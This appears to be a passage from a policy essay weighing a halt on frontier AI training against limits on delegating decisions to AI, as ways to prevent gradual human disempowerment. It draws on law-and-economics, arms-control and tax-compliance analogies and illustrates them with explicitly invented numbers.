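A hardwired pause, which replaces training-capable chips with inference-only ones, would increase the supply of inference for longer. It is meant to preserve the economic benefits of inference, which should also make the pause easier for governments to accept. Holliday told Nautilus that the new chips could run existing models very efficiently. But Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* warns that a pause could turn the leading developers into privileged monopolists unless regulators stop them from exploiting their position. High monopoly prices would slow delegation,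 so regulation that kept prices low would also help delegation spread.

A stable model might encourage adoption in another way. A company that expects a better model in four months has reason to delay an expensive reorganisation, and a ten-year pause would remove that reason. The opposite could also happen. Some companies may be investing in AI now because they expect it to improve, and they might lose interest if it stopped. The next table shows several possibilities, again with invented numbers:

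| What happens | Decisions AI can handle | Share handed over | Delegated share | Growth prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 90% | 80% | 72% | none |
| Halt, with adoption as before | 50% | 80% | 40% | 52% |
| Halt, with cheaper AI speeding adoption | 50% | 95% | 48% | 40% |
| Halt, with extra inference widening what AI can do | 65% | 80% | 52% | 32% |
| Halt, with both effects | 65% | 95% | 62% | 17% |
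| Halt, with new limits on delegation | 50% | 50% | 25% | 76% |

If a halt keeps the share of decisions AI can handle at 50%, it always leaves less delegation in the end, because people can't hand over more than AI can do. But it could increase delegation for a while. Suppose that after three years without a halt, AI could handle 70% of decisions and people had handed over 40% of those, or 28% of all decisions. If a halt made AI so cheap that people handed over 60% of the 50% it could handle, they would have delegated 30% of all decisions. Handing over anything above 56% of what AI could handle would leave more delegation at that point than no halt.

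### When a halt begins and ends

A halt prevents less delegation the later it starts. If it began when AI could handle 70% of decisions, the share of decisions delegated to AI would eventually reach 56%, and the halt would prevent about a quarter of the growth in that share. If it began at 85%, the delegated share would reach 68%, and the halt would prevent only 6% of the growth.

Some plans would pause training only very late. *Agreements Have a Clock* analyses a plan from the AI Futures Project that would wait until AI matched top human experts. By then AI could presumably do nearly all cognitive work, so the pause would do little to keep people indispensable. The AI Futures Project would wait because it is mainly trying to prevent a takeover, and it thinks extra time is most valuable when AI is already capable enough to help with safety research. Someone worried about gradual disempowerment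 should want the halt much sooner, while people can still do many things that AI can't.

Waiting may also make a halt harder to achieve. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, argues that AI able to do most jobs would be so valuable that companies would lobby intensely to keep improving it. Such AI could also disrupt society so much that a plan made beforehand might no longer work. Dickens hopes that widespread job losses would create enough public anger to outweigh the lobbying. So far, Anthropic has found no clear rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI, but the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in them had fallen by about 14%, which was only just statistically significant. People who are never hired may be less likely to blame AI than people who lose their jobs to it.

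The length of a halt matters too. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped alone, so a national halt might give institutions only that long to adapt. A halt agreed between the two countries could last years or even decades.

Companies may build many more chips during a halt, and the AI Futures Project warns that this unused potential could make AI progress extremely fast once an agreement collapsed. Offices that had spent ten years learning to hand over most of what AI could do would be ready to hand over any new decisions it became able to make. In the model, the delegated share could then jump from 40% towards 72%, leaving less time to adjust than without a halt, unless governments had used the pause to set working limits on delegation.

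## Does being easier to check justify halting training?

Someone who wants governments to halt AI training because inspectors can check a halt is relying on five premises:

1. If nobody restrains delegation to AI, people will lose much of their influence over the economy, the state and culture.
2. Inspectors can check a halt on training much better than they can check a limit on delegation.
3. People obey a rule more often when inspectors can check it.
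4. A halt on training would prevent much of the harmful delegation.
5. The better compliance is worth more than the extra benefits people would lose under a halt.

The first premise supports both remedies equally, so the choice between them rests on the other four.

A halt on frontier-sized training runs is, for now, easier to verify than limits on delegation. Inspectors can find a site with 100,000 chips, but they cannot see whether a caseworker has read a file or relied on an AI to do it. This advantage shrinks as better algorithms let smaller sites train strong models, and it does not hold for every pair of rules. For example, a cap on what AI systems may spend, checked against bank records, would probably be easier to verify than the research ban that a long halt needs.

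Tax figures support the third premise, since Americans declare their wages far more honestly than income that nobody else reports to the tax agency. But people also pay because the agency can punish them if they don't. If a superpower openly broke a treaty on training, other governments would know at once but might still be unable to stop it.

Knowing that a rival is complying can be enough if neither side wants to cheat alone. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, gives the example of two countries that could race to build superintelligence. Each country puts the chance of human extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other country does, and 10% if both go slowly. A government that sees its rival going slowly would add 40 percentage points to the risk by rushing, so it may prefer to go slowly too. Inspectors can provide the assurance it needs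 about the rival.

Verification alone is less likely to secure compliance with a limit on delegation than with a halt on training. A bank that automates its lending saves money whether or not its competitors do the same, so proof that they are obeying a limit gives it little reason to obey. A limit on delegation therefore also needs penalties for violations.

The fourth premise is the weakest. A government could try to prevent speeding in towns by banning the production of faster cars. Inspectors would need to visit only a few factories, and compliance might be almost perfect. But the cars already on the road can all break a limit of 50 kilometres an hour, just as existing AI models can make many of the decisions that people might hand over to them.

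### Krueger's case for removing the chips

David Krueger, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, gives a stronger version of the argument in an interview with Mattila, *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* (2026). Mattila asked whether governments could simply keep a human in the loop, for example by barring AI systems from controlling money. Krueger replied that enforcing this would take "unprecedented levels of surveillance", because people can run AI on their own computers. He expects an open version of any worrying model to appear within about a year, or sooner.

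Krueger thinks governments have three options. They can leave AI alone, but then competition pushes people to hand over decisions even to systems they distrust. They can police its use, which in practice means watching what everyone does on every computer. He considers that dangerous, because of the power it gives the state, and likely to fail. Or they can get rid of advanced AI chips and the means of making them, and use the time to work out the technical and social problems. Chips and chip factories are concentrated in few places, so governments could remove them without monitoring the whole population, and people would keep their ordinary phones and laptops.

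A limit on delegation is supposed to preserve people's control over their lives. If enforcing it requires the state to watch everybody, the limit defeats its purpose, so the argument is about more than which rule is easier to check.

Krueger's argument is persuasive for rules that cover everyone, but less so for rules that cover only institutions. Gradual disempowerment happens largely through banks, ministries, armies and big companies, many of which already keep detailed records and admit auditors. A government could inspect how they delegate to AI without inspecting people's own computers. It would miss many small firms and still struggle to detect when human approval is only nominal. Compliance might therefore be poor, but enforcement wouldn't require mass surveillance.

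Removing the chips would also take some surveillance, because governments would have to look for hidden chips and stop anyone from rebuilding the industry. In the long run they would also have to restrict research, since better algorithms would make the remaining chips more useful. Carlsmith finds the controls needed for chips somewhat scary, and those needed to rule out secret research on algorithms much scarier. Krueger's third option could therefore come to resemble the second if the ban lasted for decades.

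Removing chips would also limit delegation much more than halting training would. In the earlier invented example, AI's share of decisions grows from 10% to 72% without a halt and to 40% with one. If people had only small models on ordinary computers, AI might be able to handle 20% of decisions. Even if people handed over 80% of those, AI would make only 16% of all decisions. Removing the chips would prevent 90% of the growth in delegation, compared with 52% for a halt.

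This proposal would end most of today's AI services, including many that threaten nobody's influence. But Krueger's argument clearly fits it better than it fits a halt that leaves existing models running. The argument fits the hardwired pause especially badly, because that plan, which he also helped to write, would fill the world with chips designed to run AI cheaply.

### What law and economics suggest

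Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, classified methods of enforcement by the type of sanction, when the enforcer acts and who the enforcer is. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, uses everyday examples to explain the choice of when to intervene. A government can prevent an act, as when it fences a reservoir to keep polluters out. It can punish the act whether or not anyone is hurt, as when it fines a hotel for having no sprinklers. Or it can wait for harm and make the person responsible pay, as courts do after a car accident.

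Waiting for harm and then penalising it would work badly against gradual disempowerment. Shavell points out that penalties deter people only if the authorities can identify them and they have enough money to pay. When people lose influence through millions of small handovers, courts could not tell which company caused the loss, and no company could pay for it. This favours acting earlier, by limiting delegation or halting training. Prevention is especially attractive when it is cheap, as with a reservoir, where putting up a fence costs less than posting police.

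But early intervention requires the government to know in advance what is dangerous. Shavell suggests that if it cannot tell who will misuse a gun, it may do better to punish people for brandishing guns than to stop everyone from carrying them. A government that halts training likewise cannot know whether people would use a stronger model to replace officials or to help them check their work. A limit on delegation applies later, when it is clearer how people are using the model.

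Shavell also observes that regulators prefer to require equipment they can easily check, such as sprinklers, over conduct they would have to watch continuously, such as how people use barbecue grills. This would support checking chips instead of offices if a halt on training worked like sprinklers, which help put out a fire however it started. But a halt is more like a ban on larger grills, which does nothing about careless people who already own a grill.

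*A Reason for Quantity Regulation* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) explains why governments so often ban things that economists would rather tax. One of its examples is Sunday alcohol sales. A tax would let people who badly want a drink pay extra for it, but a shop could record its Sunday sales as Saturday's, and an inspector would have to study the accounts to catch it. If Sunday sales are illegal, any passer-by can see that the shop is open and call the police.

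A simple calculation shows how this can determine which rule is better. Suppose that convicting an offender is worth $100 to an enforcer, in career prospects or satisfaction, and that proving a case costs $40. Breaches of the ban cost nothing to discover, so the enforcer pursues them. Discovering an unpaid tax costs another $80, which brings the total to $120, so the enforcer doesn't pursue it. The ban is therefore the better rule in practice, even though the tax would be better if someone enforced it.

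A halt on training resembles the Sunday ban, and a rule that people must genuinely review AI's decisions resembles the tax. But in Glaeser and Shleifer's model, shutting down a trade is better than leaving it alone only because the trade does more harm than good overall. If its benefits exceed its harms, having no rule is better than having a ban that people obey. Anyone who uses their reasoning to justify a halt must therefore show that further training would do more harm than good overall, and the ease of enforcing a halt is not evidence of that.

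The same reasoning also supports blunt, checkable limits on delegation. A law could ban benefits offices from using any AI in deciding claims, instead of requiring caseworkers to consider its advice seriously. Inspectors could check invoices, software and network connections, and employees who saw the software in use could report it. The office would lose some harmless help, but inspectors would not have to find out what caseworkers were thinking.

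### Why carbon is easier to tax at the well

Climate policy seems to offer a close parallel. A government can tax carbon dioxide by taxing coal at the mine and oil at the well, with a matching charge on imports, and letting the cost pass down to whoever burns the fuel. It then deals with a limited number of producers and doesn't have to measure the exhaust from millions of cars and boilers.

This works because the carbon in a fuel largely determines the emissions. Burning a litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, no matter who burns it or why. The main exceptions, such as oil that goes into plastic or carbon that a power station captures, are few enough for the government to handle with refunds.

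The amount of compute in a training run has no such link to delegation. A hospital can use a model to suggest diagnoses that doctors then check, while an insurer uses the same model to refuse claims without human review. People can burn a tonne of coal only once, but they can copy and reuse a model indefinitely, so they could keep delegating to existing models after a halt on training.

Inference is a closer equivalent to fuel, because every automated decision uses some. But the amount of computing used is only loosely related to a decision's importance, since a life-changing decision may need less computing than a student's essay.

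### What arms control suggests

For rival states, the choice also depends on what inspectors might learn by accident. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe studied this problem in technologies with both military and civilian uses. Inspectors need closer access when the two uses are hard to tell apart, and that access exposes more secrets when armed forces and businesses rely widely on the technology.

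The first four rows of this table follow their analysis. The last two apply it to the remedies for gradual disempowerment.

| Activity | Can inspectors tell the uses apart? | How widespread is the technology? | Prospects for an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles from the 1970s | Easily | Few uses | Good, and several treaties followed |
| Warships between the world wars | Easily | Many uses | Fair, with treaties that relied on intelligence instead of inspections |
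| Nuclear fuel production | With difficulty | Few uses | Fair, with intrusive inspections |
| Anti-satellite weapons from the 1970s | With difficulty | Many uses | Poor, and talks failed |
| Frontier training | Large sites easily, their workloads with difficulty | Many uses | Uncertain |
| Delegation to AI | With great difficulty | Almost everywhere | Very poor |

Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements on military AI to fail, because military and civilian systems look alike and both are likely to become widespread. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) uses their work to reach a more hopeful view of agreements on training, because a large cluster is easier to monitor than AI in general. Inspections could still expose secrets unrelated to the treaty.

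Governments can make a training halt easier to verify. Inference-only chips would make permitted work easier to distinguish from forbidden training, and keeping military work out of inspected data centres would reduce the secrets that inspections could expose. Nobody can do anything comparable for delegation in a foreign ministry, where inspectors would need to examine the work of government itself.

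Verification therefore matters much more in a treaty between the United States and China than in domestic law, since a government can compel its own banks and ministries to open their records. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states might agree on how they use AI instead of which systems they have, and watch the effects of each other's actions. But a state could then respond only after the damage, which may be hard to reverse if officials have already forgotten how to do the work they delegated.

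### Multiplying compliance by reach

A simple formula shows how much an advantage in verification is worth:

harm prevented = compliance × reach

Compliance is the share of a rule's intended effect that remains despite cheating. Reach is the share of the harm that the rule would prevent if everyone obeyed it. Both run from 0 to 1, and the values that follow are invented.

If a halt has a compliance of 0.95 and a reach of 0.52, the figure from the earlier example, it prevents 0.95 × 0.52, or about 0.49, of the harm. A limit on delegation targets the harm directly, so its reach might be 0.90, but inspectors would miss most violations. With a compliance of 0.40, it prevents 0.90 × 0.40, or 0.36, of the harm. The halt prevents more harm in this example, although it would miss almost half of it even with full compliance.

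A halt does worse than limits on delegation if its reach falls below 0.36 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.38. That could easily happen, since the reach of 0.52 in the earlier example holds only if a halt starts now and doesn't change the adoption of existing models.

| Halt on training | Reach | Harm prevented at 0.95 compliance | Better than the limit's 0.36? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts now, with adoption as before | 0.52 | 0.49 | Yes |
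| Makes AI cheaper and speeds adoption | 0.40 | 0.38 | Barely |
| Frees compute that widens what AI can do | 0.32 | 0.30 | No |
| Starts when AI can handle 70% of decisions | 0.26 | 0.25 | No |
| Has both effects on price and ability | 0.17 | 0.16 | No |

The result is just as sensitive to compliance with the limit. The limit matches the best version of the halt once compliance with the limit reaches 0.49 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.55. American taxpayers correctly report about 45% of income that no third party reports to the authorities, and about 85% of income that third parties partly report. Delegation may be harder to check than income, but if independent records made even half as much difference, compliance could pass 0.55. The halt can therefore lose its advantage if governments wait too long to begin it, or if they get AI suppliers and banks to report how institutions use AI.

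The formula also shows why perfect verification cannot justify a halt by itself. Raising the halt's compliance from 0.95 to 1 increases the harm prevented by less than 0.03. Starting the halt while AI is less capable, or stopping companies from flooding the market with cheap inference, could make several times as much difference.

### Subtracting the costs

A rule that prevents more harm may still be worse if people have to give up more for it. If uncontrolled delegation would cause 100 units of harm, the halt prevents 49 and the limit 36. The halt is then the better choice only if the losses it causes exceed the limit's by less than 13 units.

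A halt on frontier training might cost one unit to police but deprive people of 20 units of benefits, such as new medicines that a stronger model would have helped to find. A limit on delegation might need many auditors, costing four units, and lose five units of benefits by stopping useful automation. The halt then scores 28 and the limit 27. If the halt lost 25 units of benefits, its score would fall to 23, below the limit's. Nobody can measure these quantities accurately enough to tell which policy is better when the scores are this close.

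The longer a halt lasts, the more these lost benefits matter. Carlsmith discusses the extreme case in which safe superintelligence would end all deaths from disease and ageing. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, or 0.75%. So for people alive today, each year of delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance that AI kills everyone by at least roughly 0.75 percentage points. Carlsmith thinks a pause could easily achieve this for some years, though perhaps not for decades, and would accept more delay for the sake of future generations.

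Gradual disempowerment could end only in a loss of influence, which most people would consider less bad than death. If it is half as bad, each year of delay would have to reduce its probability by 1.5 percentage points. If stronger AI would also prevent only a tenth of deaths, a reduction of 0.15 points would be enough. The case for a long halt therefore depends heavily on how much good people expect from the models they would forgo.

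### How much cheating each rule can survive

A level of compliance that is high enough for a limit on delegation can be too low for a halt on training. If 95% comply, the developers who break a halt may still train a stronger model and let everyone use it, while the offices that break a limit on delegation hand only their own decisions to AI.

Suppose 20 organisations could train a forbidden model, and each independently has a 95% chance of obeying the halt. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For the halt to have a 95% chance of holding, each organisation would need about a 99.7% chance of obeying. If one violation ruined the halt, the halt's expected effect would fall from 0.49 to about 0.19, well below that of the limit on delegation.

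Speed matters as much as detection. Daley warns that inspectors who discover a run only after someone has trained and copied the model are too late to prevent its spread. Even a government that can shut down a data centre cannot recall a file that has spread to thousands of computers. Daley therefore wants checks during training, followed by quick challenges and agreed penalties.

A halt can still work despite more cheating if it is meant to prevent gradual disempowerment than if it is meant to prevent a takeover. One secret superintelligent system might be enough for a takeover, but gradual disempowerment involves millions of offices delegating to AI, and they cannot delegate to a model they don't know exists. A company that wants to sell a forbidden model has to reveal it, and governments can then forbid banks and ministries from buying it. The main exceptions are a government that uses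 a secret model in its own army or administration, and a developer who publishes the weights.

Partial compliance with a limit on delegation usually does some good. If 40 of 100 offices obey the limit, people still make the decisions in those 40, and inspectors who get another ten to comply raise the number to 50. Imperfect enforcement is therefore worthwhile from the start.

Competition can undo that advantage. Suppose there are 100 companies of equal size. Forty obey the limit and stay the same size, while the other 60 delegate more and grow 10% a year. The 40 companies have 20% of the business after ten years and 9% after 20. They all still obey the limit, but the harm it prevents has fallen from 0.36 to 0.08. If the other companies grew only 2% a year, the 40 would still have 31% of the business after 20 years.

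Penalties can protect law-abiding companies only if they make cheating unprofitable. If a company saves $1 million a year by breaking the rule and expects inspectors to catch it one year in ten, the fine must exceed $10 million. New York's law on hiring software allows fines of less than $550,000 a year for one continuing violation.

A partly obeyed limit could last much longer in courts and benefits offices, because they do not lose customers to faster rivals. It would be least stable in finance and other industries where small gains in speed bring large profits, and between armies that fear each other.

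### Objections to a halt

One objection is that governments would be regulating what they can measure instead of what is dangerous. Developers might respond by connecting many smaller models, and the public might believe AI progress had stopped when it had hardly slowed. Defenders can reply that most laws use imperfect substitutes. Speed limits, for example, save lives even though they don't measure how dangerously someone drives. But a substitute has to track the harm, and training compute will track it less well as people get more out of existing models. Daley considers training compute a defensible warning sign for the near future but not a permanent one. A halt based on it would need regular revision.

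A second complaint is that a halt punishes developers for what their customers do. A company that sells its model only as an assistant could lose its business because banks misuse other models. Customers who check everything the model tells them would lose out too. But governments sometimes restrict a product because they cannot control its users, and AI companies share some responsibility when they advertise how much work their agents can do alone. The complaint is strongest where inspectors can identify the misuse at reasonable cost. If a bank's payment records would expose unsupervised spending, a government should regulate the bank before it stops the developer.

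A halt would also give enforcers a lot of power. Mattila warns that governments would gain extraordinary authority over information and private business, and that politically connected companies might benefit. Carlsmith worries less about domestic regulators, because an AI regulator could approve models without controlling them, just as an aviation authority can ground planes without building any.

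Carlsmith thinks an international body would be more dangerous because rival states have no neutral authority they all trust. If the body could approve new training as well as forbid it, its staff would need to see each country's most valuable secrets. A single state or coalition might enforce the halt through military dominance, or democratic countries might lose their lead to authoritarian ones. Negotiators could reduce the danger by dividing authority between several bodies and setting a date when that authority expires.

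If governments rejected a halt, power could still become concentrated in the leading AI companies. Limits on delegation also give power to officials, who would need access to confidential files in thousands of offices. An abusive government could use that access against its opponents more easily than it could use a count of chips. A training halt is narrower, which is an advantage here as long as governments don't extend it into a broad ban on research.

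### Faster diffusion with targeted limits

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, favors almost the opposite of a halt. Its 2026 report responds to a July letter in which over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research. The report proposes thresholds for especially risky research. A company that crossed one would get incentives to move staff and chips into safety work or into spreading existing AI more widely.

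The report sets five criteria for new policies. They should target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and they should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, or preferably speed it up. They should have little downside or be useful even if the feared risks never appear. They should also avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage and avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

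The second criterion conflicts with preventing gradual disempowerment, because offices delegate more to AI as it spreads. The Institute for Progress is mainly concerned with cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems and the power of leading companies. Moving chips from secret research to public services makes sense given those concerns. It could also help people keep some influence, if small firms and private citizens got tools that only large institutions would otherwise have. But a ministry could hand its decisions over to the same tools, and none of the five criteria would prevent that.

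In a companion article, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues admit that they are not certain the benefits of pacing exceed its drawbacks. They fear badly designed regulation, so they focus on preparations that would be useful anyway.

The most relevant preparation is research on verification. The Institute for Progress says that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of it. Without better tools, governments that want to restrict only dangerous research may be able to verify only a complete halt. The think tank therefore wants a data centre designed so that its work can be verified. It also wants a competition in which teams make mock agreements about their chips and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that a rival cheated.

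If a halt is preferable today because inspectors cannot check anything more precise, the argument for choosing it over a narrower rule weakens as their tools improve. But most of the proposed tools examine chips, so they would help governments distinguish kinds of AI development much sooner than they would show whether an official had read a file.

Another compromise is to restrict the kinds of AI that companies build. Carlsmith describes a proposal by Anthony Aguirre to build "tool AI" instead of systems that combine high ability, generality and autonomy. If such tools could advise people but not act for long without them, the rule would discourage delegation without stopping all progress. Carlsmith suspects that people would have to give up more than Aguirre hopes. Inspectors would also have to find out what a model can do, in addition to how much compute was used to train it. A firm could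 still connect an advisory tool to a program that carries out its advice.

### The case for using both

A halt on training limits what AI can do, while a limit on delegation restricts how much of that work people hand over to it. Each therefore addresses the part of the problem that the other does not.

In the earlier example, a halt with a 95% chance of holding prevents 49% of the growth in delegation. The example can also include a limit on delegation that 40% of institutions obey. Those institutions hand over 20% of the decisions AI can handle, and the rest hand over 80%. On its own, this limit prevents about 35% of the growth. Together the two rules prevent about 69%, which is much more than either achieves alone but less than the sum, because some decisions would stay with people under either rule.

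A training halt and limits on delegation could also strengthen each other. If models stop improving, companies that ignore the delegation limits gain less of an advantage over those that obey them, so partial compliance lasts longer. The halt would give governments time to introduce independent records of AI use and to test whether human review works. If the halt later collapsed, delegation limits that already worked would reduce the surge in delegation.

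A government that both halted training and limited delegation would have to pay for both, and one with little political support might manage neither. Such a government could still begin with the measures that need no treaty. Reporting rules for AI payments, automatic records in public offices and bans on AI in a few especially important decisions would be useful whether or not a halt followed. An early census of AI chips would make a later halt easier.

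The order of the two remedies matters because they lose value in different ways. A halt can prevent less with each further year of training, while delegation without limits leaves fewer people each year who know how to do the work that a limit would reserve for them.
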